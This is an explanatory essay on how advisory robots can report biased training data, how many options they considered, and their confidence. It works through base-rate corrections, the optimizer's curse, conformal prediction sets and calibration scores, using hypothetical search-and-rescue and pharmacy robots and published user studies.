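| Biased labels | A scout robot learned what "dangerous" means from police reports, and officers filed more of them in the district they patrolled most | How the reports compare with what search teams found |
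| A sensor that errs in one direction | A rangefinder reads every distance 10 cm short | The 10 cm |
| Changed conditions | A medicine-checking robot learned a tablet's colour before the manufacturer changed it | Which tablets have changed |

Researchers have documented several of these problems in software that robots use. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) cite audits in which person detectors, a component of social robots, were more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people. A search robot with such a detector could report that a room is empty when a child is in it.

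The clearest case of learned stereotypes comes from a simulated robot arm. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published control method that other researchers had already run on physical robots. The method relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images to captions from the internet and could learn any prejudices in those captions. Hundt and colleagues put passport-style photographs of people on blocks and gave the robot commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box".

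Across 1.3 million trials, the robot packed blocks with men's faces about 50% of the time and women's about 40%. It chose a Black man's face roughly 10% more often when asked for a "criminal block" than when asked for a "person block". It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity as doctors.

Azeem and colleagues later tested language models on tasks that robots might perform around people, including rescue and home assistance. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". Neither study had a decision maker who could overrule the robot, so they show that robots can carry these biases but not whether a warning would help people correct for them.

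### Working out the correction

Suppose the scout robot learned in a town where half the buildings were dangerous, and it now reports a 78% chance of danger. In the present town, only 5% of buildings are dangerous. The correction is simplest in odds, the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety:

corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of danger here ÷ odds of danger in the training data)

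The reported odds of danger are 0.78 ÷ 0.22 = 3.55. The training odds are 1, because half the training buildings were dangerous. The odds here are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying 3.55 by 0.0526 gives corrected odds of 0.187, which is a 15.7% chance of danger.

Counting buildings makes the drop less surprising. Suppose the robot gets readings like these in 71% of dangerous buildings and 20% of safe ones. If 1,000 of the 2,000 training buildings were dangerous, 710 dangerous buildings and 200 safe ones would produce these readings, so 78% of the buildings with such readings would be dangerous. If only 100 of 2,000 buildings in the present town are dangerous, 71 dangerous buildings and 380 safe ones would produce them, so the share falls to 15.7%. The sensors work as well as before, but many more safe buildings cause false alarms.

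The person can make this correction if the robot says "half my training buildings were dangerous" and she knows the local rate. The warning "my data may be biased" isn't enough, because it is equally true in the last three rows of this table.

| Dangerous buildings in training | Dangerous buildings here | Robot's report | Corrected chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 20% | 78% | 47% |
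| 50% | 5% | 78% | 15.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 78% | 94.9% |

In the last row, the robot was trained where danger was rare, so its report is too low. Someone who responds to a vague warning by trusting the robot a little less would adjust its report in the wrong direction.

Even a large correction may not change what a person should do. At the scout robot's building, gear is worth using above a 6.7% chance of danger, so the person should wear it whether the chance is 78%, as reported, or 15.7%, as corrected. With these two towns, the correction reverses her choice only if the robot reports a danger between 6.7% and about 58%. If it reports 50%, for instance, the readings are not evidence either way and the chance of danger here is the usual 5%, so she should leave the gear off. In the later version of the simulation, the threshold is 22.2%, so correcting the 78% report reverses the choice and she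 should leave the gear off. A robot that follows need-based disclosure would therefore mention its training town in the later version but could omit it in the earlier one.

A robot that shows only the weight of evidence avoids this bias, because its readings favour danger by a factor of 3.55 in both towns. But the factor would be wrong if the buildings here were also darker than those in the training images. The correction works only when the sensors respond to danger the same way in both places.

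### Can people see the skew for themselves?

If people noticed bias when they looked at training data, a robot could reveal the bias by showing them some of the data. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people notice it, using a screen-based system that classifies facial expressions. Across three experiments, 769 people saw examples of the photographs used to train the system. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In another, every face was white.

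In Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants reported no bias. They generally became suspicious only when the system performed badly, for example by misreading Black people's expressions. Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice a problem, but often did so only when the unhappy faces were Black.

A scout robot's user would be at a similar disadvantage. If the robot showed her a dozen training images of well-lit rooms, she might not notice that none showed a dark room. She also can't safely wait for bad performance to reveal the bias, because it can lead to an injury.

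Summaries of the data may work better than examples. In *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021), 27 people read about four imaginary systems on screen. They saw charts and answers to questions about how the developers had collected the training data, whom it covered and what errors it contained. Two systems had data with obvious flaws, such as small samples and an uneven mix of people, while the other two had fairly balanced data. Median trust was 26.5 for the systems with flawed data and 31.0 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. Twelve participants said the demographic charts gave them a clear picture of possible biases.

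However, the flawed data always belonged to systems for bail decisions and facial expressions, and the balanced data to systems for university admissions and speech. People may trust a bail system less regardless of its data. Participants rated the systems without using their advice, so lower trust doesn't show that they would have caught more errors. They also had far longer to study the charts than anyone has at the door. Reading four explanations and answering the questionnaires took them about 31 minutes, or nearly eight minutes per system.

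Disclosure can also reassure people for the wrong reason. Five of the 27 participants trusted the systems more just because somebody had explained the data. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity, either in the training data or among the people who labelled it, were associated with higher trust and a stronger expectation of fairness. A robot that reports "I learned in 40 towns" could gain trust in the same way even if all 40 were brightly lit. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, warn that explanations of training data can score well on the usual measures while leading people to overestimate how much they understand. They propose warning labels that list what an explanation does not cover.

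### Does knowing about the bias improve decisions?

The largest test with professionals, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), used a screen-based aid for diagnosis. In it, 457 hospital clinicians judged from written cases and chest X-rays whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how their accuracy changed when they saw a model's predictions.

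| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up 2.9 points | Up 4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | Down 11.3 points | Down 9.1 points |

With the biased models, the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The explanations gave clear clues by highlighting irrelevant features of the X-rays, such as low bone density in patients over 80, an example from the University of Michigan. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

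The trial tested whether clinicians could discover a bias from explanations of single predictions. Clinicians who saw a highlighted patch of bone had to infer that the model was biased, and they couldn't tell from the highlight which way or how far to correct the prediction. A message such as "this model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80" would give them the direction, and they might use it better. The trial is strong evidence against relying on people to infer a bias, but much weaker evidence about the effect of telling them plainly.

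*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing plain disclosure. Participants judged on screen whether loan applicants would repay on time, with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each set of ten profiles, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time but only two of the five women. The model used gender directly for some participants, and for others it used the applicant's university, which can be a proxy, or stand-in, for gender because some universities admit only women.

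After the first ten profiles, participants learned that the model treated men and women unequally. Some of those in the university condition also learned how strongly each university was linked to gender. The effects differed from those of explanations alone:

- Charts of how much each variable counted helped people recognise the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, the charts made people agree more with the biased predictions.
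- When the model used the university, learning about both the bias and the link to gender made people more aware of the unfairness. So did a partial disclosure combined with the charts. People then predicted repayment for more women, and their decisions became fairer.

This is the best evidence here that people can act on a disclosed bias. The disclosures that worked named both the group the model treated unfairly and the variable responsible. A scout robot might use a similar proxy if it learned to associate shuttered windows with danger because shutters were common in a heavily policed district. Its user would need to be told about the shutters as well as the district.

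But Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by how equally people treated the two groups. A person can treat them more equally by approving more women without knowing which of them will repay. Similarly, a person at the door who became equally more or less suspicious of every building still wouldn't know which ones hold gunmen. The difference between decisions before and after disclosure may also partly reflect practice, since everyone had already judged ten profiles.

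A more recent experiment shows how a warning about bias can change people's behaviour without helping them correct for that bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make imaginary parole decisions alone, with recommendations from a screen-based aid, and with recommendations plus a display of the aid's supposed ethnic bias. People showed less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they decided alone, and slightly less than with the recommendations alone. But the bias figures came from a random number generator, and the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, so the display couldn't have helped people undo a real bias in the advice. It may have reminded them to examine their own judgements, which is useful in a parole decision but wouldn't help much with a camera that fails in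 the dark.

Research on human advisers suggests that people may correct too little for a bias even after a clear disclosure. In an experiment Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

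This applies to robots only by analogy. Disclosing a bias doesn't make a robot exaggerate, so that half of the effect doesn't carry over, but its user may still discount its estimate too little. Suppose she hears the robot's estimate of 78% and, knowing that danger is rarer here, moves only halfway to the correct 15.7%. She then acts on about 47%, which is still above the 22.2% threshold, so she makes the same wrong choice as someone who never heard the warning.

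### Datasheets and who reads them

A robot can't report that half its training buildings were dangerous unless somebody recorded it. Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for such records, called a datasheet, and Anik and Bunt based their explanations on it. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process, intended uses, distribution and maintenance. Many machine-learning researchers now publish one with their data.

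Gebru and colleagues wrote the form mainly for developers, who have time to read it and can choose another dataset. Even developers don't always use such documents. OpenAI published a model card, a similar document about a trained model, for CLIP. In it, OpenAI put any deployed use outside the model's intended scope and called untested use potentially harmful. Hundt and colleagues looked at the robotics papers that used CLIP and found that one included a model card of its own and mentioned possible bias in an appendix. None of the others discussed CLIP's card or racial or gender bias. One conference accepted three of these papers, and nobody raised the problem in the public reviews.

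Azeem and colleagues cite a study by Widder and Nafus that helps explain this. Model developers tend to leave bias to application developers, including roboticists, who tend to regard it as the model developers' responsibility. The decision maker comes last in this chain and has the least power to change the data.

Datasheets also leave gaps that no reader could fill. CLIP's training data is private, so a robotics company that uses it can't count how many images show dark rooms. And a datasheet describes the data at the time of its creation, so it can record that half the training buildings were dangerous, but not that 5% are dangerous in a town the robot hasn't visited yet. The search team would have to get that figure from its own records or the local police.

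Most of a datasheet isn't useful at the door of a building. Before the mission, a technician could pick out the few facts that local conditions might contradict, such as the share of dangerous buildings in the data and the darkest room in the images. If the building in front of the robot doesn't match one of these facts, the robot could then mention it.

### Why not fix the bias instead?

If designers know that a rangefinder reads 10 cm short, they should add 10 cm in the software. It would be unreasonable to ask every user to do it, and some would forget. Likewise, if the designers know the base rates in both towns, the robot can report 15.7% itself, without mentioning the 78% or its training data.

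Disclosing a bias after correcting for it can even do harm. A person who hears "15.7%, and half my training buildings were dangerous" might apply the correction a second time. She would get just under 1%, leave the gear off and enter a building where the probability of danger is still more than twice the 6.7% threshold. A robot that mentions a bias therefore has to make clear whether its figure already corrects for that bias.

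Still, designers can't correct every bias they know about, because the local rate of danger may be known only to the user, and only on the day. In that case the robot can do the arithmetic and leave the user to judge whether the local rate is above a threshold. With readings that favour danger by a factor of 3.55, gear is worth using whenever more than about 2% of the town's buildings are dangerous. In the later simulation, the threshold is about 7.5%. In the first case, the robot could report "Wear the gear unless fewer than 2 in 100 buildings here are dangerous". Most people with a rough idea of the local rate could apply that without knowing anything about odds.

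Other repairs need data that nobody has yet. A team may learn from one failed search that its robot misses children under rubble, long before it has enough images to retrain the detector or even estimate the miss rate. The team can't give users a numerical correction, but the robot can still tell them which way it errs and what to do, as in "I often miss children, so search this room yourself." The person can follow that advice without estimating a probability. Another obstacle is that developers may use a finished component without retraining it, as they did with CLIP in the robot that Hundt and colleagues tested. A company in that position may have to choose between warning its users and replacing the component.

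Hundt and colleagues reject disclosure as a remedy for the stereotypes they found. They also argue that correcting individual disparities is inadequate, because developers can never check every case a model trained on the internet might get wrong. They recommend that developers pause, rework or even abandon such systems until they can show that the systems are safe. This recommendation is too strict for a rangefinder with a known error, but it is much more convincing for the "criminal block" command, because a photograph of a face contains no evidence of criminality. No base rate or warning label could turn the robot's choice into useful advice, and the right response to the command is to refuse it. The simulated robot did nothing in only 33% of trials, whereas Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have done nothing in all of them.

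## How many options to consider, show and report

A robot can mislead people even when its data are unbiased. If it compares a hundred routes using imperfect estimates and recommends the one that looks fastest, the journey will usually take longer than it predicted. This error tends to grow with the number of routes it compares. People who act on the recommendation therefore have some reason to ask how many options the robot considered, but telling them that the route is "the best of 200" doesn't help them much.

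### Considered, feasible and shown

A hypothetical robot plans a rescue crew's route through a damaged building. It considers 200 routes, finds 12 that meet its constraints (wide enough for a stretcher, no locked doors), and shows three to the crew leader. The 200 measures the planner's work, the 12 how much choice the building leaves, and the three how much the leader has to read.

The number of options considered is the hardest to interpret, because planners avoid examining most options one by one. Suppose the robot has found a route that takes 17 minutes. It then explores a way through the north wing that has taken 10 minutes so far, and the rest would take at least 8 even in a straight line. Every route that begins this way takes at least 18 minutes, so the robot discards them all, perhaps thousands, without completing one. Programmers call this pruning, and it is safe here because the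 remaining journey can't be shorter than 8 minutes. Some planners use riskier pruning, such as keeping only the 20 most promising partial routes at each step, and can discard the best route.

A planner that completes three routes may therefore have ruled out thousands of others. Another may complete 200 that all follow the same corridor and differ only in which side of a pillar they pass, so the planner with the higher count may have searched less widely. It would be more useful to report the number of distinct ways in, such as the main stairs, the ramp and the east stairs, although a designer has to decide how different two routes must be to count separately.

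The robot's reason for excluding an option can matter more than any of these counts. Suppose the robot ruled out the east stairs because its map shows a locked door, and the crew leader has the key. She can correct the plan if the robot mentions the locked door, but not if it reports only that it considered 200 routes.

To find out which exclusions are worth mentioning, the robot can plan again with one constraint removed at a time. Suppose the best route takes 17 minutes, but would take 9 if the door were open and 16.5 if the stretcher were narrower. The robot should mention the door and can leave out the stretcher. This need-based disclosure works only for constraints represented in the robot's model. If the east stairs are missing from its map, removing constraints won't reveal a route that uses them.

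### Why the winner disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed why the best-looking option tends to disappoint. Choosing an option because it looks best causes this tendency, even when the estimate for each option is right on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the estimate for the option a robot chooses is, on average, at least as high as that option's true value. The robot chooses the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as high for the chosen option as for the best one. This difference averages zero for the best option, because the estimates are unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

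The effect is largest when all the options are equally good, because the winner then ranks first only because of a lucky error. The table assumes that every route actually takes 20 minutes and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Smith and Winkler give the excess for up to ten options, and the figure for 100 comes from the same calculation.

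| Routes compared | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average time reported for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 18.9 minutes |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17.7 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 minutes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 15.0 minutes |

If the crew has air for 18 minutes, a robot that compares two routes will typically report a time longer than that, so the crew will know not to go. If the robot compares ten routes instead, it will typically report a time of 17 minutes, and the crew will run out of air 2 minutes before the end of the route.

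Real options differ in value, so the option that looks best is more likely to be the best. With three equally good options, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the robot picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are two apart, it falls to 0.21. The original paper reported an excess of only 0.22 at one standard deviation apart, which made the Problem appear to shrink faster than it does. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation.

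Options that are near-copies of each other need a different correction. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is then too high. If the errors coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average.

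The 200 versions of one corridor are close to this second case. Suppose 95% of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as a wrong assumption about how fast the crew walks. The robot then overrates the best of the 200 by about 0.61 standard deviations, hardly more than it would overrate the better of two unrelated routes. With independent errors, the figure would be about 2.75. A crew leader who heard "best of 200" and discounted the estimate as if the errors were independent would discount it far too much. The discount also wouldn't protect her against the shared error, because a wrong walking speed affects every route and comparing them can't reveal it.

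### Correcting the estimate instead of reporting the count

Smith and Winkler propose that the analyst treat each estimate with disciplined scepticism, using Bayes' rule to combine it with what she expected beforehand. When true values and errors both follow normal curves, this means shrinking every estimate towards the usual value:

corrected estimate = usual value + w × (estimate − usual value)

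w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose routes through buildings like this one usually take 20 minutes, and both the route times and the robot's errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Then w is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5, and the robot should correct a 14-minute estimate to 17 minutes.

| Routes compared | Winner's average estimate | Average after correction |
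|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 100 | 12.9 minutes | 16.5 minutes |

The corrected times match the true ones on average. The wider search finds a route about 1.4 minutes faster, but the raw estimates put the gain at 2.7 minutes. Considering more options is still worthwhile, as long as nobody relies on the raw estimate for the chosen route.

The correction can also change which route ranks first. Suppose the robot estimates 14 minutes for a tunnel it knows only from a rough sketch, with an error of 4 minutes, and 16 minutes for a corridor it has just scanned, with an error of 1 minute. For the tunnel, w is 0.2 and the corrected time is 18.8 minutes. For the corridor, w is 0.8 and the corrected time is 16.8 minutes, so the robot should recommend the corridor.

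A robot that has made this correction has much less reason to report how many options it considered. The correction changes an estimate of 14 minutes to 17 whether the robot compared ten routes or a hundred. As with a disclosed bias, reporting the count could lead someone who knows about the optimizer's curse to correct for it again.

Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is where the probabilities come from. If the robot learned its usual value in intact offices and is now in a collapsed hospital, it will shrink its estimates towards the wrong number. A simpler safeguard is to record the predicted and actual times of the routes it recommends. If routes predicted to take 15 minutes have taken 19 on average, that gap already includes the effect of the optimizer's curse. The record goes out of date if the robot gets a faster computer and starts comparing ten times as many routes.

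### Letting uncertainty decide how many to show

When a robot can't tell which answer is right, it can show several. Conformal prediction varies the number with the robot's uncertainty. It produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. A designer could instead fix the number at three, but then the person would have to read three answers even when the robot is nearly certain, and the list might omit the right one when the robot is less certain.

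A hypothetical medicine-checking robot looks at a loose tablet and assigns a probability to each of four medicines. Its designer wants the set to contain the right medicine at least 80% of the time, so the permitted error rate, α, is 0.2.

1. A pharmacist identifies nine tablets that the robot did not learn from. These are the calibration data.
2. For each tablet, the robot computes a score: 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct medicine. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
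3. The designer multiplies the number of calibration tablets plus one by 1 − α, and rounds up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth score, 0.70, becomes the threshold.
4. For a new tablet, the robot shows every medicine whose score is at most 0.70, which means every medicine with a probability of at least 30%.

If the robot assigns the four medicines probabilities of 48%, 35%, 12% and 5%, it shows the first two. If it assigns one of them 92%, it shows only that one. With the error rate α set to 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth score, 0.90, and the robot would show three medicines for the first tablet. The number shown therefore depends on both the tablet and the error rate the designer chooses.

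The guarantee follows from the ranking. If the new tablet is just like the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, and it falls within the first eight 80% of the time. In general,

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the robot's probabilities are inaccurate. It does require the calibration tablets and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that the new tablet differs from the others only in the order in which they came. If a manufacturer changes a tablet's colour after the calibration, the guarantee no longer applies.

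The 80% target is also an average across all tablets. A robot whose sets contain the right answer for 95% of common tablets but only 20% of rare ones meets the target if one tablet in five is rare. The method can also produce an empty set. If the robot gives the four medicines 28%, 26%, 25% and 21%, none reaches 30%. It should then tell the pharmacist that it can't identify the tablet, since a blank screen could look like a fault.

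### What a set leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory of conformal prediction does not settle how a person should best use a prediction set. For example, a set of two medicines doesn't show whether both are equally likely to be right or one is ten times as likely as the other.

At the scout robot's door, this can lead someone into danger. Suppose the robot's sets contain the correct answer in 95% of buildings. In half of the buildings it shows both "safe" and "dangerous", which can't be wrong, so all of its errors fall in the other half, where it shows a single answer and is wrong 10% of the time. If that single answer is always "safe", the chance of danger when the robot shows only "safe" is 10%. This is above the 6.7% threshold for wearing the gear, so the person should wear it. Yet she could easily take "95%" to mean that the chance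 of danger is 5% and leave the gear off.

### Do people choose better from a set?

The experiments with human participants tested screen-based aids. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set that was about as likely as those three to contain the right one.

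People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers on all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with a version of the method that produced slightly larger sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The conformal sets did not consistently save time.

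Much of the benefit came from sets that contained a single answer. Such a set is in effect a recommendation, so these results give little support for having a robot offer options without recommending one. The experiment had no group that always saw the model's top answer. In the emotion task, that answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with any of the sets.

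*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did compare a single recommendation with sets of options. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, the conformal sets were no better than the other two displays and sometimes worse. On images the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost, which the model had not been trained on, people were more accurate with the conformal sets.

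The second result is encouraging because bad weather is a normal problem for a robot's camera. The distortion breaks the condition for the guarantee, but in this experiment the sets grew when the images became harder and still usually contained the right answer. The sets could become very long. Even for ordinary images, about 5% of them contained more than 60 of the 1,000 possible labels. Participants did not seem to notice the sets' advantage on distorted images. When asked what they would pay for each kind of help, they valued the sets about the same as the alternatives, or a little less.

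A designer can also stop people from choosing anything outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict design with a lenient one in which people could pick "Other" and give a different answer. The 2,751 participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Participants were more accurate with the strict design than with the lenient one at every error rate that performed reasonably well.

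This is less surprising given that, if the set omits the right answer in 5% of cases and people go outside it in 10%, at least half of their departures must be mistakes. But the strict design guarantees a wrong answer whenever the set omits the right one. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count it as harm when a person who would have succeeded alone fails because of the restriction. Their method lets a designer cap how often this happens, with some loss of accuracy. If people working alone would be right in 76% of the cases where the set omits the right answer, a set that omits it in 5% of cases would cause this harm in 3.8% of all cases.

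The strict design suits the experiment better than it suits a robot. Every photograph in the experiment belonged to one of the 16 categories, and the calibration images came from the same collection as the rest. But a pharmacist may be holding a tablet that isn't in the robot's database. If the robot accepted only the medicines in its set, she would have to record an answer she knew was wrong, and she would no longer be making the final choice.

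### A robot that asks when several actions remain

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots and tested it on both simulated and physical ones. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and conformal prediction narrows them down. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

Unlike in decision support, the robot here acts and the person advises, but an advisory robot could use the same rule to decide when to recommend one option and when to offer several. The medicine-checking robot could name the tablet if its set contained one medicine, and otherwise show the candidates and ask the pharmacist to look at the marking. The designer's choice of α, the permitted error rate, then controls how often the robot interrupts the pharmacist. With α at 0.2, it would ask about the tablet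 whose candidates have probabilities of 48% and 35%. With a higher α, the set could contain only one medicine, and the robot would not ask.

Like the rules for timing explanations, this rule fails when the robot is confident and wrong, because its set then contains only the wrong answer and the robot doesn't ask. The guarantee limits how often this happens on average, but only if the tablets resemble those in the calibration data.

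### Can there be too many options?

In psychology, "choice overload" is the idea that extra options can make people choose badly, regret their choice or put it off. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite studies of it as a reason to expect smaller sets to help, and their own results supported this, except on the easiest images.

The wider evidence on choice overload is less clear. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. A 2015 analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman linked overload to particular conditions, such as options that are hard to compare and people who are unsure what they want. This research doesn't establish a maximum number of routes to put on a screen.

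Much of the research also concerns shopping, where no option is objectively right and people can walk away. A rescue crew has to go in, and one of the routes is fastest. The experiments on set size can't measure the value of showing the crew a fourth route, because their smaller and larger sets both contained the right answer, so extra options could only distract people. Suppose a fourth route has a 2% chance of being the best one. Showing it improves the crew's decisions only if it draws them away from the best of the other three less than 2% of the time and they recognise its merits when it is best.

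The display affects how many options people can compare. *Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making* (Newendorp, 2024) describes a 2015 study by Behymer and colleagues in which people preferred one scatter plot for comparing several options, and a separate bar graph or a matrix for questions about a single option.

A robot might instead run several planners and report what each one recommends. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested the closest equivalent on screen. In their main study, 260 people made yes-or-no predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answers. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants always had two options, so the study concerns the number of advisers, not options.

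Three AIs were better than one in two of the tasks. In the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task. When the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

People followed the majority of a three-AI panel much more often when all three AIs agreed. In the income task, when a person's first answer was right and the majority was wrong, the person kept the right answer 60% of the time if one AI disagreed with the other two, but only 21% of the time if all three agreed. When the person's first answer was wrong and the majority was right, the person switched to the right answer 90% of the time if all three agreed, compared with 46% if one disagreed.

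Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose AIs that made different predictions, although all had learned from the same records. Three planners that share a map and a walking speed will agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence, just as 200 versions of one corridor tell you less than 200 separate routes. A robot that reports "all three of my planners recommend the ramp" should add that all three use the same map.

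### Telling people how hard the robot searched

A reported count could also signal effort. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton found that people can prefer a website that shows its work while they wait to one that returns identical results immediately. One example was a travel site that showed which airlines it was searching.

These experiments used websites rather than robots, and they measured how much people valued a service without testing whether they could tell good results from bad. If the effect carries over to robots, "I compared 200 routes" will make the crew leader more confident in the recommendation. But unless the robot corrects for the optimizer's curse, comparing that many routes is a reason to be more sceptical of the predicted time.

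A direct test would give everyone the same recommended routes, some of them wrong, from the same physical robot. One group would hear no count, a second would hear that the robot had considered two routes, and a third that it had considered 200. A fourth would hear no count but would learn which exclusion had made the most difference, such as the locked door. To make these statements true, the experimenters would need to run the planner with different limits and use only cases in which it reached the same recommendation. They would measure how often each group rejected the wrong routes and accepted the right ones, and how long they expected the journey to take. If hearing "200" makes people accept more wrong routes, the robot should keep that number in its log for technicians and tell the crew leader about the locked door instead.

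## Does a stated confidence level improve decisions?

A crew leader who learns why the robot ruled out the east stairs still has to decide how much to trust the route it recommends instead. Many systems state a confidence figure to help with this, such as "83% sure". At the scout robot's door, a person can compare that figure directly with 93.3%, the confidence above which she can leave her gear off. But the figure may not match how often the robot is right. Even if it matches on average, she may learn nothing from it about the building in front of her.

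### How to check a confidence figure

A calibrated robot is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. A single decision can't show whether a robot is calibrated, because even a calibrated robot should be wrong in about one of every five cases where it states 80%.

Researchers therefore sort many reports into bins by stated confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of reports that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, apply to people's confidence in their own answers:

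ECE = Σ (reports in bin ÷ all reports) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented robot with 100 reports.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 points |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so an underconfident robot could get the same score.

Chance also adds to the score. If a perfectly calibrated robot makes ten reports at 80%, the share that is right will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. Physical tests are slow, so a robot may have only a few dozen runs, and it can then score badly by chance alone.

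A robot with a good ECE can also be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a robot always states 90% confidence, and is right in 99% of bright buildings and 63% of dark ones. If a quarter of the buildings are dark, it is right 90% of the time overall and its ECE is zero, even though it is wrong in 37% of the dark buildings.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The scout robot with the faulty camera was wrong in 16.7% of cases. If it had reported 83% confidence at every building, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence level would not have helped anyone tell which reports to doubt.

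A second robot is right equally often but varies its stated confidence. In this example, each robot calls 120 buildings safe, and 20 of those buildings are dangerous. As before, gear adds 60 seconds and an injury adds 900.

| Robot | Stated confidence | Best choice | Average loss per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 83% at all 120 buildings | Gear everywhere | 60 seconds |
| Varying | 97.5% at 80 buildings, 55% at 40 | Gear at the 40 doubtful buildings | 35 seconds |

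Both robots are calibrated, but the second saves 25 seconds per building because its stated confidence separates the doubtful cases from the rest. The first always states the same confidence, so the person learns nothing beyond its overall error rate. The two robots have the same ECE but different Brier scores. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, is 0.139 for the first robot and 0.099 for the second.

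### The evidence behind a percentage

A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A robot whose "safe" reports were right in 7 of 9 trials and one whose reports were right in 780 of 1,000 can both say "78%". The 95% confidence interval for true accuracy (by Wilson's method) is 45% to 94% for the first robot and 75% to 80% for the second.

The difference can change a single decision. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the trials, the chance that the next report is right is

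(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

This gives 72.7% for the first robot and 77.9% for the second, so the danger is 27.3% with the first and 22.1% with the second. In the later version of the simulation, gear is worth using when the danger is above 22.2%. The person should therefore wear it with the first robot but could leave it off with the second, where the danger is just below that threshold.
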